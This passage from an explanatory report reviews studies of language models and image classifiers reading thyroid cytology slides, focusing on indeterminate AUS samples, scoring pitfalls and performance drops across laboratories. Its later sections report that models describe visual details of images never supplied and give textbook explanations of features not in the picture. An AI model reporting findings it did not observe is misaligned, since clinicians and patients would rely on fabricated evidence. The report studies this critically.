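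Those slides were difficult, and pathologists in practice can cut more sections or ask for special stains. In the study by Cibas and colleagues, local and expert pathologists agreed on benign or malignant for 91% of 776 removed nodules. But most of their disagreements were about invasion, with one side diagnosing follicular or oncocytic carcinoma and the other calling the nodule benign. A model marked wrong for calling such a nodule malignant could have been right according to another pathologist.

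Low-risk tumours add to the problem because the AUS risk depends on whether they are counted as positive. Counting them raises the risk among operated nodules from 61.9% to 76.2% in Shenzhen and from 14.8% to 17.7% in Łódź. Whether a tumour is labelled NIFTP also depends partly on geography. Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues report NIFTP rates of 0.5 to 5% in Asia and 15 to 20% in North America and Europe, and explain that Asian pathologists apply stricter nuclear criteria and call many of the same tumours follicular adenomas. If a developer trained a model on Japanese histology and tested it on American histology, some of its apparent errors would be differences in naming.

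Hospitals also differ in how they count tiny papillary cancers found by chance in the removed gland. The Łódź group found 59 of them, 0.5 to 7 mm across, and excluded them all. Limani and colleagues counted theirs as malignant, even when the cancer was not in the main nodule. Under that rule, a needle sample from a benign nodule can count as a missed cancer because of a tiny cancer elsewhere in the gland.

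### What could a better reader improve?

A better reader could help most with inconsistent thresholds. Software could measure the share of cells in microfollicles instead of estimating it, and apply the 70% line consistently. People can also improve through training, second opinions and feedback on their AUS rates. Greater consistency would be a real gain, because the experts in the Cibas study often disagreed with their own earlier readings. But a consistent threshold can still be wrong. For example, a model trained on the Edirne laboratory's categories would probably learn to consistently call a great many samples AUS.

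A better reader can help with a poor sample mainly by noticing the problem while the patient is still in the room, in time to ask for another pass of the needle. Nobody can recognize cells that the needle left behind, and a confident "benign" reading of a sample that missed the tumour could do harm by making a repeat seem unnecessary.

No reader can see invasion in loose cells, but the cells may contain subtler signs of how a tumour behaves. In the Indonesian study, pathologists were much better at guessing from the tissue whether a tumour was BRAF-like or RAS-like (kappa 0.74) than at agreeing on invasion, and 10 of the 15 got every case right. An image classifier might detect such signs in needle samples and improve the estimate of risk, but this needs to be tested. Even a correct guess of "RAS-like" would not settle whether the tumour is benign or malignant, because RAS mutations occur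 in adenomas as well as carcinomas. For the 52-year-old patient, even the best possible reading of a few sparse microfollicles would still be a reason to take another sample.

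## Can a general-purpose language model read thyroid cytology images?

The models of early 2025 could not. In *Prompt engineering and diagnostic accuracy of multimodal large language models*, Dalal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) tested two leading general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on thyroid samples. Neither agreed with cytopathologists much more often than chance. Both companies have since replaced these models several times, but nobody appears to have published a test of a 2026 general-purpose model on thyroid cytology images. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from cervical smears, chest samples and tissue sections.

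### Sixty-three cases and two prompts

Dalal and colleagues, most of them at a teaching hospital in Kalyani, India, used 63 thyroid samples that expert cytopathologists had classified by consensus. Four were nondiagnostic, 37 benign, 5 follicular neoplasm, 7 suspicious for malignancy and 10 malignant. The group left out AUS because they considered it too ambiguous for a model to interpret and because experts disagree about it so often.

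For each case, the experts picked eight photographs, four in each of two stains, half at low and half at high magnification. On 9 January 2025, a script sent all eight to each model at once, with the patient's age and sex. The prompt asked each model to describe the number of cells, their arrangement, the nuclei, the background and any notable findings, mostly in 20 words or fewer, and then give a diagnosis and a Bethesda category from I to VI.

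The group then sent the same 63 cases again with a revised prompt. They told each model that it was "a conservative pathology expert", that overdiagnosis can lead to unnecessary procedures, and that a sample had to meet several established criteria before the model suggested malignancy. They gave no matching warning about missed cancers.

The first four rows of the table give the results from Dalal and colleagues. The last two rows, calculated from their case mix, show what a program would score if it ignored the images and always gave the same answer.

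| Run | Exact match | One category off | Two or more off | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first prompt | 10 (15.9%) | 18 (28.6%) | 35 (55.6%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 18 (28.6%) | 21 (33.3%) | 24 (38.1%) | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first prompt | 8 (12.7%) | 16 (25.4%) | 39 (61.9%) | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conservative prompt | 14 (22.2%) | 33 (52.4%) | 16 (25.4%) | 0.09 |
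| Always "benign" | 37 (58.7%) | 4 (6.3%) | 22 (34.9%) | 0 |
| Always "AUS" | 0 (0%) | 42 (66.7%) | 21 (33.3%) | 0 |

A program that always answered "benign" would match the experts twice as often as the best run, but its kappa would be zero because its answers carry no information about the patient. The models did at least slightly better than zero, though a kappa of 0.09 is very low compared with the 0.74 to 0.84 that pathologists have reached with one another on archived slides.

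The "AUS" row shows what is wrong with giving credit for near matches. Answering AUS for every sample in the set would always be wrong, yet it would be within one category of the correct answer for two thirds of them. Only one of the four runs, Claude with the conservative prompt, came within one category more often (47 of 63). The credit also treats all one-category errors as equal, even though calling a suspicious sample "follicular neoplasm" confuses two categories with very different risks of cancer.

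### What the conservative prompt changed

The group also scored the models on a simpler question, whether a sample was malignant. They counted the 17 suspicious or malignant samples as positive and the other 46 as negative. The published percentages correspond to the counts below, which again include the result of giving the same answer for every sample.

| Run | Flagged, of 17 positive | Cleared, of 46 negative | Correct, of 63 | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
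|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first prompt | 12 (70.6%) | 27 (58.7%) | 39 (61.9%) | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 1 (5.9%) | 46 (100%) | 47 (74.6%) | 0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first prompt | 12 (70.6%) | 19 (41.3%) | 31 (49.2%) | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conservative prompt | 2 (11.8%) | 46 (100%) | 48 (76.2%) | 0.12 |
| Always "not malignant" | 0 (0%) | 46 (100%) | 46 (73.0%) | 0 |

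The conservative prompt raised both models' overall accuracy, with Claude improving from 49% to 76%. But always answering "not malignant" would score 73%, just two cases fewer than Claude's best run. In ordinary practice, only about 8% of samples are suspicious or malignant, compared with 27% here, so always giving that answer would be right about 92% of the time while missing every cancer.

The index in the last column is a fairer measure. A reader who flags samples at random will flag the same share of positives and negatives, so sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the index is zero. A perfect reader scores 1. Claude scored 0.12 with both prompts. With the conservative prompt, it raised 27 fewer false alarms but also flagged 10 fewer positive samples. The new wording in effect raised its threshold for flagging a sample, with no sign that it made Claude better at telling the two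 groups apart.

GPT-4o's index fell from 0.29 to 0.06, but part of the fall could come from a change in its threshold for flagging an image rather than a loss of ability. Any reader who calls nearly every image benign will have an index near zero, however skilled they are.

The numbers are also small. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 17 is about 44% to 90%, so the models' true sensitivity with the first prompt could have been anywhere from mediocre to good. The intervals for one and two out of 17 end at about 29% and 36%, below the first interval, so the drop in sensitivity is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Claude's index of 0.12 with the first prompt has a margin of error of roughly 0.26 either way, so it's unclear whether the model could distinguish the groups at all.

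"Sensitivity" also has a narrower meaning here than in studies based on surgery, because the reference standard was the experts' category. It is the share of samples the experts called suspicious or malignant that the model also placed in those categories. Some of the seven suspicious nodules were probably benign, and one or two of the five follicular neoplasms may well have been cancer. The data don't show whether the model was ever right when it disagreed with the experts.

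Despite its perfect specificity, Claude put most of the benign samples in the wrong category. With the conservative prompt, it gave the exact category in only 14 cases, so at least 23 of the 37 benign samples must have received another category. Assuming the group drew the line for the model's answers between categories IV and V, as it did for the experts', Claude called those samples nondiagnostic, AUS or follicular neoplasm, and the two-way score counted them all as correctly identified as benign. In a clinic, the patients could have faced a repeat needle biopsy, a molecular test or an operation for a harmless goitre.

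### An easier test than a real slide

An expert had already looked through the slides and picked eight informative views, so the models didn't have to do the searching that makes up a large part of a cytopathologist's work. But eight photographs can't establish whether the whole slide has enough cells. They also can't show what share of all the follicular cells lie in microfollicles, which helps to separate AUS from follicular neoplasm. If the expert photographed the most crowded areas, even a careful estimate of that share could be far off.

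Leaving out AUS made the test easier by removing the samples that divide experts, and the models still did badly, as Dalal and colleagues point out. But it also made the test harder, because the prompt still offered all six categories, so a model that expressed doubt by answering AUS would always be marked wrong. The study has no case comparable to the 52-year-old patient with an AUS result, and five follicular neoplasms are too few to judge the models well on the other indeterminate category.

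The group tested the revised prompt on the same 63 cases as the first prompt. New cases would have made a fairer test, since a prompt that suits one set may suit another less well. The group also reports a single answer per case for each model and prompt, and a model may well answer differently when given the same images again.

How often a flag is correct also depends on the case mix. Suppose GPT-4o with the first prompt had read 1,000 ordinary samples, 80 of them suspicious or malignant, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the study. It would have flagged about 56 of the 80, along with about 380 of the other 920. A cytopathologist would have considered only about one in eight of the flagged samples suspicious or malignant.

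### Did the descriptions match the cells?

Each reply included a short description of the nuclei, the cell pattern and the background. This could be useful even if the category was wrong, because a cytopathologist could check the description against the slide. It could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Expert pathologists rated each whole report as accurate, acceptable or not acceptable, but Dalal and colleagues don't report a separate check of the descriptions against the photographs.

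The experts' ratings of the reports seem to have depended mostly on how close the model's category was to their own. With the conservative prompt, they rated 47 of Claude's reports accurate or acceptable and 16 not acceptable. Claude also came within one category of the experts in exactly 47 cases and was further off in 16. In the other three runs, the number of reports rated accurate or acceptable differed from the number of cases within one category by only two to four. The 75% approval for Claude's reports is therefore weak evidence that it described the cells correctly. In the same run, it failed to flag 15 of the 17 suspicious and malignant samples.

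*Illusion of competence* (Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues, 2026) did check whether a model's explanations matched the images, but for blood cells. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on labelled blood cells and asked it to explain its answers. A specialist classified 110 of the cells without the model's help, then rated how well each explanation fitted what was visible. Nearly all the explanations of correct answers were excellent, but 30% of the explanations of wrong answers were poor or misleading. In one case, the model described a kidney-shaped nucleus as divided into segments. Kukuljan and colleagues conclude that the model often gave a textbook description of the cell type it had chosen instead of describing the cell in the picture.

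If this also happens with thyroid samples, a model that has already produced a diagnosis of papillary carcinoma could report grooves and pseudoinclusions that aren't there. The model's stated confidence would be little help in spotting these errors. For the original GPT-4o, the correlation between stated confidence and being right was 0.03, and further training raised it only to 0.20.

Some newer models describe images that they have not received. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others about pictures without attaching any, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, reports that the effect was particularly strong in medical diagnostics, where the tests included questions about pathology slides.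 If an upload fails, a model could therefore still produce a report that looks genuine. Most thyroid samples are benign and contain colloid, so an invented description would often be roughly right.

Investigators can easily measure how much models rely on the wording of questions by running the same questions without the images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaseScope*, using tissue sections and some of the newest models tested on pathology images, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6. The models had to judge whether statements about the tissue and its cells were true, and half of the statements were. The four commercial models got 83 to 93% right with the images and 64 to 83% without them. The images added 10 to 20 percentage points, so the models were clearly using them. But the models could also work out a good deal from the wording, so the scores with images, taken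 alone, overstate how much they learned from the images. Dalal and colleagues report no such comparison for the thyroid.

### How much can a better prompt do?

The thyroid study is a warning about prompts that push a model in one direction, but other prompt changes have sometimes helped. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers in Taiwan tested models from late 2024 on 177 images of blood, urine and parasites from laboratory proficiency tests. When they replaced a list of 20 options with an open question, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 72.3% for GPT-4o. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, because two investigators judged the open answers and accepted synonyms. Medical technologists scored close to 100% on the same images.

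The Taiwanese group also asked the models to describe the image before naming the cell. This raised the best models' accuracy on blood smears by 8 to 12% but made little difference for urine and parasites. Asking a model to reconsider helped with urine but hardly with blood. For cervical smears, *Evaluation of general-purpose large language models as diagnostic support tools* (2025) found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning or from submitting several images of the same diagnosis, with OpenAI's o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

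Showing a model labelled examples seems more promising than assigning it an expert role. Kukuljan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 one example of each type of blood cell, and its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cells and false labels) rose from 0.24 to 0.59. On cervical cells, which they divided into 29 classes, the same method raised the score only from 0.06 to 0.15, with chance at 0.04. An obvious next step would be to try labelled thyroid images, either supplied by a person or retrieved by the model from a reference collection.

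A model's answer can change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Zhang and colleagues asked models to choose among ten diagnoses, then repeated each question with the options in every rotated order. The best model picked the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time, but it was right in all ten orders for only 61.7% of the cases. A laboratory that tests a prompt once per case will miss this instability. If rearranging the prompt changes the model's answer for a thyroid nodule between AUS and benign, it also changes the patient's next step.

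### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on cervical smears

The closest thing to a newer test on thyroid images is *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting Cervical Cytology*. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 cases from a teaching website run by Hologic, a company that makes cervical screening equipment, and used the company's diagnoses as the reference. The models had to apply the Bethesda system for cervical cytology, which has different categories from the thyroid system of the same name.

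GPT-5 gave the exact diagnosis in 47% of cases and Gemini in 48%. Grouping diagnoses that lead to similar management raised both figures to 66%. In telling abnormal smears from normal ones, GPT-5 had a sensitivity and specificity of 74% each, while Gemini had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 71%. On the index used in the thyroid table, GPT-5 would score 0.48 and Gemini 0.55, well above GPT-4o's best thyroid result of 0.29.

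The two studies differ in too many ways to compare their scores directly, though some of the difference may reflect progress. Images on a teaching site are chosen because they show something clearly, and the models may have been trained on them. The overall scores also hide large differences between categories. Gemini labelled 82% of the high-grade precancerous lesions correctly, mainly because it applied that label so often, while GPT-5 recognized only 20% of infectious organisms.

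In the other cervical study, researchers submitted each of 200 small images 5 to 10 times to a customized GPT-4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sensitivity for abnormal cells ranged from 85% to 100% and specificity from 67% to 93%. Naming the abnormality was much harder, at least for o3, which recognized 89% of the normal images but only 6% of the high-grade lesions. The researchers advise against using such models as diagnostic support.

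Pathologists recognize high-grade cervical lesions largely by their nuclei, as they do papillary thyroid carcinoma. Good results on cervical smears would therefore be some evidence that a model could learn to recognize papillary carcinoma. They would be much weaker evidence that it could learn to interpret samples made up of microfollicles, where the nuclei may look unremarkable.

### Chest samples and tissue sections

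In *Large Language Models Utility for Rapid On-Site Evaluation in Interventional Pulmonology*, Flaschner, Kramer and colleagues (2026) tested models on smears from 48 chest and neck biopsies. They used the final histology as the reference, which is stronger than the one in the thyroid study. A lung doctor chose one to three fields per smear. With "atypical" counted as abnormal, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering flagged all 38 malignant cases but cleared only 3 of the 10 benign ones. The hospital's cytologists had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 78%.

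Always answering "malignant" would have been right in 79% of cases here, so that is the baseline to beat. The same imbalance affects Gwet's AC1, the measure of agreement that Flaschner and colleagues prefer. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on it and the cytologists scored 0.53. When the researchers counted "atypical" as benign instead, GPT-5's score fell to 0.06 and the cytologists' to 0.35. Anyone who tests a model on thyroid samples that include AUS will also have to choose how to count it, and that choice could change the scores just as much.

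Gemini 2.5 also flagged almost everything in that study, which fits its behaviour on cervical smears. GPT-5 is harder to characterize. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31 pathologists on tissue sections from 300 cases. GPT-5 called 33.5% of the malignant tumours benign, compared with 8.9% for Gemini, while Gemini called more of the benign tumours malignant (19.6% against 10.7%). So GPT models erred towards calling chest smears malignant but towards calling tissue benign. A laboratory can't assume that a model's threshold on one kind of sample will hold for another.

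Lems and colleagues also found that when pathologists misjudged a benign or malignant tumour, they more often placed it in an in-between group, "in situ" or "uncertain", while the models more often classified a benign tumour as malignant or the reverse. In thyroid cytology, a model that answered "benign" where a cytopathologist would choose AUS could end the investigation without a second sample.

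The newest models still have a version of this problem. In the *CaseScope* tests, the four commercial models classified 10% to 34% of malignant or in situ cases as benign or non-neoplastic. Many questions included, as a possible answer, a disease that experts commonly confuse with the correct one. When the models got these questions wrong, they chose that look-alike 33% to 45% of the time. On diseases that appeared in both of Zhang and colleagues' collections, the models also scored 13 percentage points lower with images from published atlases than with a hospital's teaching images.

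On the other hand, endocrine organs, the group that includes the thyroid, were among the easiest in the *CaseScope* tests. That is a reason to try current models on thyroid samples, but not to expect the same results, because a tissue section can show whether a follicular tumour has broken through its capsule and an aspirate cannot.

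## Do models trained on cytology slides do better with indeterminate samples?

Image classifiers trained on thyroid slides separate clearly benign samples from clearly malignant ones far better than unaided general-purpose models. The evidence is much more limited for AUS and follicular neoplasm. In the most encouraging study, a classifier reclassified about a fifth of the indeterminate samples as benign, apparently with very few cancers among them. In another, the classifier flagged nearly every AUS nodule, including benign ones. Several developers excluded AUS or merged it with other categories.

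### How a classifier turns a slide into a score

In *Thyroid Cancer Malignancy Prediction From Whole Slide Cytopathology Images* (2019), Dov, Kovalsky and colleagues describe an early whole-slide classifier from Duke University. They used 908 nodules that surgeons later removed, so histology was the reference standard for every slide.

A typical slide scan measured 150,000 by 100,000 pixels. The scanner recorded nine focal planes, one micrometre apart, but the group used only the middle one and shrank it by a factor of four to keep the computing time reasonable. Each pixel then covered about one micrometre, so a nucleus the size of a red blood cell was only seven or eight pixels wide. The fine grooves of papillary carcinoma would be hard to make out at that scale, so the classifier probably relied more on the size, colour and arrangement of the cell groups.

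Next, the software has to find the follicular cells, because most of a slide is blood and empty space. A cytopathologist marked 5,461 groups of follicular cells on 142 slides. For counterexamples, the developers took patches at random, since nearly all of them contain no follicular cells. They trained a first neural network on these examples to tell the two apart, and for each new slide it picks the 100 patches most likely to contain follicular cells.

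A second network scores each of those patches, and the average of the 100 scores is the slide's score. The software then compares the slide's score with a set of thresholds to choose a Bethesda category from II to VI. The same score also serves as the prediction of cancer, so a higher category always goes with a higher predicted risk.

Averaging patch scores works well if all the follicular cells on a slide come from the same tumour, as Dov and colleagues assumed. It works less well when only a few groups of cells look abnormal. If 95 patches score 0.1 and five score 0.9, the average is 0.14, which looks reassuring, but a cytopathologist would worry about those five. Many AUS samples have only a few abnormal groups. In the Edirne series, most nodules with marked nuclear changes in only part of the sample, or with marked changes in a sparse sample, were cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in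 Thyroid Cytopathology* (Negrelli, Frascarelli and colleagues, 2025) describes newer systems that learn how much weight to give each patch, which could help with focal atypia if the training slides include enough of it.

The Duke group held back 109 slides for testing. The classifier predicted cancer about as well as three cytopathologists who read the same slides. Every nodule it placed in the benign category was benign, and every one it placed in the malignant category was cancer, including some that the original pathologist had put in categories III to V. But the group had excluded test slides that were badly out of focus or had fewer than six groups of follicular cells. Sparse samples are a common reason for an AUS result, so the test was probably easier than routine work.

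### What leaving slides undecided contributed

Dov, Elliott Range and colleagues (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Screening and Ancillary Testing for Thyroid Cytopathology*, tested a later version that could abstain. It gave a definite answer for 130 of 288 slides (45%). Cancer was present in 2.7% of the nodules it called benign and 94.7% of those it called malignant, close to the rates for cytopathologists' benign and malignant categories among operated nodules (4% and 97%). The model's rates exclude the 158 slides for which it gave no definite answer.

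A classifier can miss fewer cancers among the nodules it calls benign by abstaining more often, even if its ranking of nodules stays the same. Suppose it ranks 100 indeterminate nodules, 25 of them cancers, from least to most suspicious. The lowest fifth contains one cancer, and the next four fifths contain three, five, seven and nine. If the classifier calls the lowest 60 nodules benign, nine of them (15%) will be cancers. If it calls only the lowest 20 benign and abstains on the rest, one of the 20 (5%) will be a cancer.

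Tralongo, Ballato and colleagues (2026), in *The role of artificial intelligence in thyroid cytology of indeterminate nodules*, repeat the best-known result from the Duke study, that the system reclassified 21.3% of indeterminate cases as benign with a risk of malignancy of 1.8%. The 21.3% matches the 23 of 108 cases reported in the original study. But 1.8% can't be the share of those 23 nodules that were malignant, because even one cancer would make it 4.3%. The Duke group may have averaged several test runs or adjusted the figure for how common cancer is, but there is no explanation in the study's summary.

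However the 1.8% risk was calculated, 23 nodules are too few to establish a figure that low. Even if none of them was cancer, the 95% confidence interval would reach about 15%. But the result is unlikely to be luck. If a quarter of the 108 nodules were cancer, a random choice of 23 would include at most one cancer less than 1% of the time. The group also reports similar results for all the samples taken in one calendar year, which are a better guide to ordinary practice than a selected set.

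The classifier seems to find some harmless nodules among the indeterminate ones. It did not clear the other 85, so those patients would still need a repeat FNA, a molecular test or an operation. The 108 may include some category V samples, because the group's 2019 paper counted that category as indeterminate.

### Is a flagged AUS sample any closer to a diagnosis?

The study with the most patients at outside hospitals is *Deep learning models for thyroid nodules diagnosis of fine-needle aspiration biopsy* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024). The team trained its models on 11,254 slides from 4,037 patients, then tested them on 5,638 slides from 2,914 patients at four Chinese hospitals and on 537 samples collected after training. The main task was to match the Bethesda category rather than to predict the surgical result.

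The study reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive sample a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The models' AUROC for separating benign samples from suspicious and malignant ones was between 0.965 and 0.991 at the four hospitals. It fell to between 0.930 and 0.971 when the positive group also included AUS and follicular neoplasm.

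These are good scores, but in the second task a model gets credit for ranking an AUS sample above a benign one. The 52-year-old patient already has an AUS result and needs to know whether the nodule is cancer, so confirming that her sample isn't clearly benign gives her no new information.

Wang and colleagues come closer to answering that question with 186 AUS samples whose BRAF V600E mutation status was known. The models classified 39 of the 43 samples with the mutation (91%) as malignant. But the study's summary doesn't report how many of the other 143 samples they also classified as malignant, and a model that classified every sample as malignant would have scored 100%. Samples with this mutation also tend to have conspicuous nuclear changes, so they are probably easier to classify than other AUS samples.

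*Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier in an earlier study by Hirokawa and colleagues had a sensitivity of 94.7% for AUS nodules but a specificity of only 14.4%. Among 100 AUS nodules with the third edition's mean cancer risk of 22%, the classifier would flag 21 of the 22 cancers, along with 67 of the 78 harmless nodules. The risk for a flagged patient would rise only from 22% to 24%. About 12 patients would be cleared, and one of those would have cancer, a risk of around 9%, which is more than twice the risk of an ordinary benign result.

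The 14.4% specificity is also the low end of the 14.4% to 100% range that Tralongo and colleagues cite from a 2025 systematic review by Poursina and colleagues. Differences in classifier quality may explain only part of this range. A classifier that rarely flags anything can reach 100% while missing most cancers, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the conservative prompt. High specificity is also much easier to achieve on clearly benign samples than on AUS, and verification bias can lower specificity further in studies that rely on surgery. In a small study, even 100% can be weak evidence, because a classifier that clears ten out of ten harmless nodules could still have a true specificity as low as 69%.

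Adding other information may help more than a better reading of the cells. Tralongo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues that combined software-assisted ultrasound, the cytology category and clinical data. Its best model had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 91.3%, and correctly classified 90.5% of nodules in categories III and IV. The result can't show how much the slides contributed, but it fits the finding from Łódź that ultrasound class affected an AUS nodule's risk of malignancy more than its cytological subgroup did.

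### Reading with a classifier's help

Wang and colleagues also tested their models as an aid for junior cytopathologists. With the models' help, specificity rose from 88.7% to 99.3% and overall accuracy from 87.7% to 94.8%. The published confidence intervals suggest that a little over half of the 537 samples were negative, which would put sensitivity at about 87% without help and 90% with it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from reducing false alarms rather than finding more cancers. Several of the study's authors work for Cells Vision, a medical technology company in Guangzhou.

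Healio's *AI model highly accurate in determining malignancy of thyroid nodule images* (2024) describes a South Korean reader study by Lee and colleagues. They collected 306 slides from 86 institutions and cut out nearly 16,000 small patches showing either papillary carcinoma or benign cells. Three experienced cytopathologists judged 1,031 patches. They were right 88.9% of the time on their own and 95.8% of the time when they could see the AI model's answers. Sensitivity and specificity both improved.

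The classifier scored 99.7% on the same patches, so the cytopathologists would have scored even higher by copying its answers. But it had scored only 94.9% on its official test set, with a specificity of 90.4%. It had also scored 99.7% on its training patches, so some of the 1,031 patches in the reader comparison may have come from slides it had trained on. Su and colleagues warn about this kind of leakage and recommend keeping all the images from one patient in the same part of the data. The cytopathologists had also seen the patches once before, which alone may have helped them a little.

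A less ambitious aid finds the cells and leaves the judgement to a person. *Use of Machine Learning-Based Software for the Screening of Thyroid Cytopathology* (2022) explains that cytopathologists reading slides on a screen have to search through large areas of blood and empty space to reach the few informative groups. Tralongo and colleagues report that readings from a gallery of informative regions agreed almost perfectly with readings of the whole slide. Still, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* cautions that an accurate score for the slide doesn't prove that readers will work faster or miss less, especially with sparse samples. If the software skips the only atypical group, the person looking at the gallery won't see it.

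### Systems that drop or merge AUS

*Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* (Lou, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-TFNA, which was developed with the largest collection of samples, 20,803 from seven Chinese centres, including 4,421 used for training. Unlike the Duke classifier, AI-TFNA outlines individual nuclei, sorts cells and clusters into 17 types, and combines the results into a category for the slide. Its developers could in principle report how many cells of each type it found, which a cytopathologist could check.

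AI-TFNA's headline results are an accuracy of 93% for nondiagnostic samples, a specificity of 97% for benign ones, and a sensitivity of 85% for suspicious and 84% for malignant ones. These results leave out AUS and follicular neoplasm. The system was 96.5% accurate when compared with histology, but Su and colleagues report that this comparison covered 1,884 slides, all from categories II, V and VI. It therefore gives no evidence about which indeterminate nodules are cancer.

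*ThyroidEffi 1.0* (Pham-Ngoc, Vu-Tien and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on photographs from a military hospital in Hanoi, one per patient. The system chooses between benign, malignant and a middle group that combines Bethesda categories I, III, IV and V. The paper justifies this grouping by the usual practice in Vietnam, where all four categories lead to further investigation or possible treatment. But the group puts a patient who only needs a second sample together with one whose nodule has a 74% risk of cancer.

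One of the developers took a different approach in a later system. Pham Ngoc (2026), in *TAM-Chain*, used only categories II, V and VI and added a rule for abstaining. The system examines an image at low magnification and produces three probabilities. It then calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.16 bits, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give about 1.56, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three categories. The system gives its answer if the entropy is below a set threshold. Otherwise it moves to a higher magnification, and if the entropy is still too high at the third and highest level, it refers the case to a pathologist.

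On 235 images from the original source, TAM-Chain referred 45% of cases to a pathologist and missed no suspicious or malignant sample among those it classified without referral. But none of its three categories is correct for an AUS sample. The model might give the three nearly equal probabilities and refer the sample, or it might confidently classify the sample as benign because the cells look benign enough. The test included no AUS samples, so it can't show which is more common.

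The table shows how each system or its main evaluation treats the two indeterminate categories. The 2025 system in the fifth row, which Negrelli and colleagues describe, reached 97% accuracy on the three categories it included.

| System | AUS | Follicular neoplasm |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, 2023 (Dov and colleagues) | Moved to benign if the score is low enough | Same |
| ThyroPower (Wang and colleagues) | Counted as positive with IV, V and VI in one of two main tests | Counted as positive with III, V and VI in the same test |
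| AI-TFNA (Lou and colleagues) | Absent from the comparison with histology | Absent from the comparison with histology |
| Lee and colleagues' patch classifier (Healio) | Left out | Left out |
| TCS-CNN (Negrelli and colleagues) | Left out | Kept as a separate category |
| ThyroidEffi (Pham-Ngoc and colleagues) | Merged with I, IV and V | Merged with I, III and V |
| TAM-Chain (Pham Ngoc) | Left out | Left out |

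### Why results can drop in another laboratory

Pham-Ngoc and colleagues retested ThyroidEffi on 1,015 images from a specialist thyroid hospital in northern Vietnam. Its AUROC fell slightly for benign samples (0.98 to 0.95) but much more for malignant ones (0.96 to 0.84) and the merged middle group (0.95 to 0.74). TAM-Chain also did worse on 1,015 outside images. Its F1 score, averaged over the three categories, fell from 0.97 to 0.70, and the share of cases it referred to a pathologist rose from 45% to 67%. Referring more cases is the right response to unfamiliar images, but it means pathologists must still review most of them.

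Staining is one likely cause of such drops. Colours vary between Papanicolaou and Diff-Quik, and between batches of the same stain, depending on the dye's age, the acidity and the time in each bath. Negrelli and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn these colours instead of cell shapes. If most of the cancers in the training set came from a hospital with darker stains, the classifier could mistake dark slides from other hospitals for cancer.

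The preparation method changes the cells. In a conventional smear, the operator spreads the material directly on the glass, leaving thick areas and overlapping groups. In a liquid-based preparation, the laboratory rinses the needle into a preservative and deposits a thin, cleaner layer of cells. Negrelli and colleagues note that the liquid-based method often scatters fragile follicular cells and oncocytes and can make colloid harder to see. Both effects matter for the indeterminate categories, where cell arrangement and the amount of colloid are important clues. AI-TFNA's developers trained it on liquid-based slides from three hospitals, and the outside hospitals also used liquid-based methods. Its results may therefore not hold in a laboratory that uses smears.

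Scanners differ in colour, sharpness and file compression, and most were designed for thin, flat tissue sections. In a thick smear, some cells lie above or below the plane in focus, so a groove or pseudoinclusion may be blurred in the only image the classifier receives. Recording several planes helps, but it takes longer and produces much larger files, and most laboratories record only one.

Pathologists can also have trouble with scans. In a small Turkish study, *Diagnostic concordance of remote WSI-based thyroid cytology compared to conventional cytological diagnosis* (Şahin, Yalçin and colleagues, 2026), one pathologist read 13 cases under the microscope and two others read single-plane scans of them. Each of the two agreed with the microscope reading in nine cases, and most of the disagreements involved categories III to V. For the one sample called AUS under the microscope, one chose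 follicular neoplasm and the other chose benign. Because different people read the slides and the scans, ordinary disagreement between pathologists could account for much of this.

Software can correct some of the colour differences. Lou and colleagues adjusted outside slides to match a standard, which raised AI-TFNA's sensitivity by 1.9% and its specificity by 8.1%. The larger gain in specificity suggests that unfamiliar colours had mainly caused false positives. But colour correction can't sharpen a blurred nucleus or regroup scattered cells.

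Some of the apparent loss may also come from the labels. ThyroidEffi used the diagnoses of the second hospital's cytopathologists as the reference standard there, and laboratories vary widely in what they call AUS. A classifier that had learned the first hospital's labeling patterns would score lower at the second even if it distinguished the cells equally well. This could help explain why performance fell most in the middle group.

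Performance does not always drop at outside hospitals. Wang and colleagues' models did at least as well at three outside hospitals (0.939 to 0.971 for AUS and above) as at their own (0.930). These models were trained on several times as many patients as ThyroidEffi and on whole slides rather than single photographs, and either difference could have helped.

### Thirty-six slides and a language model

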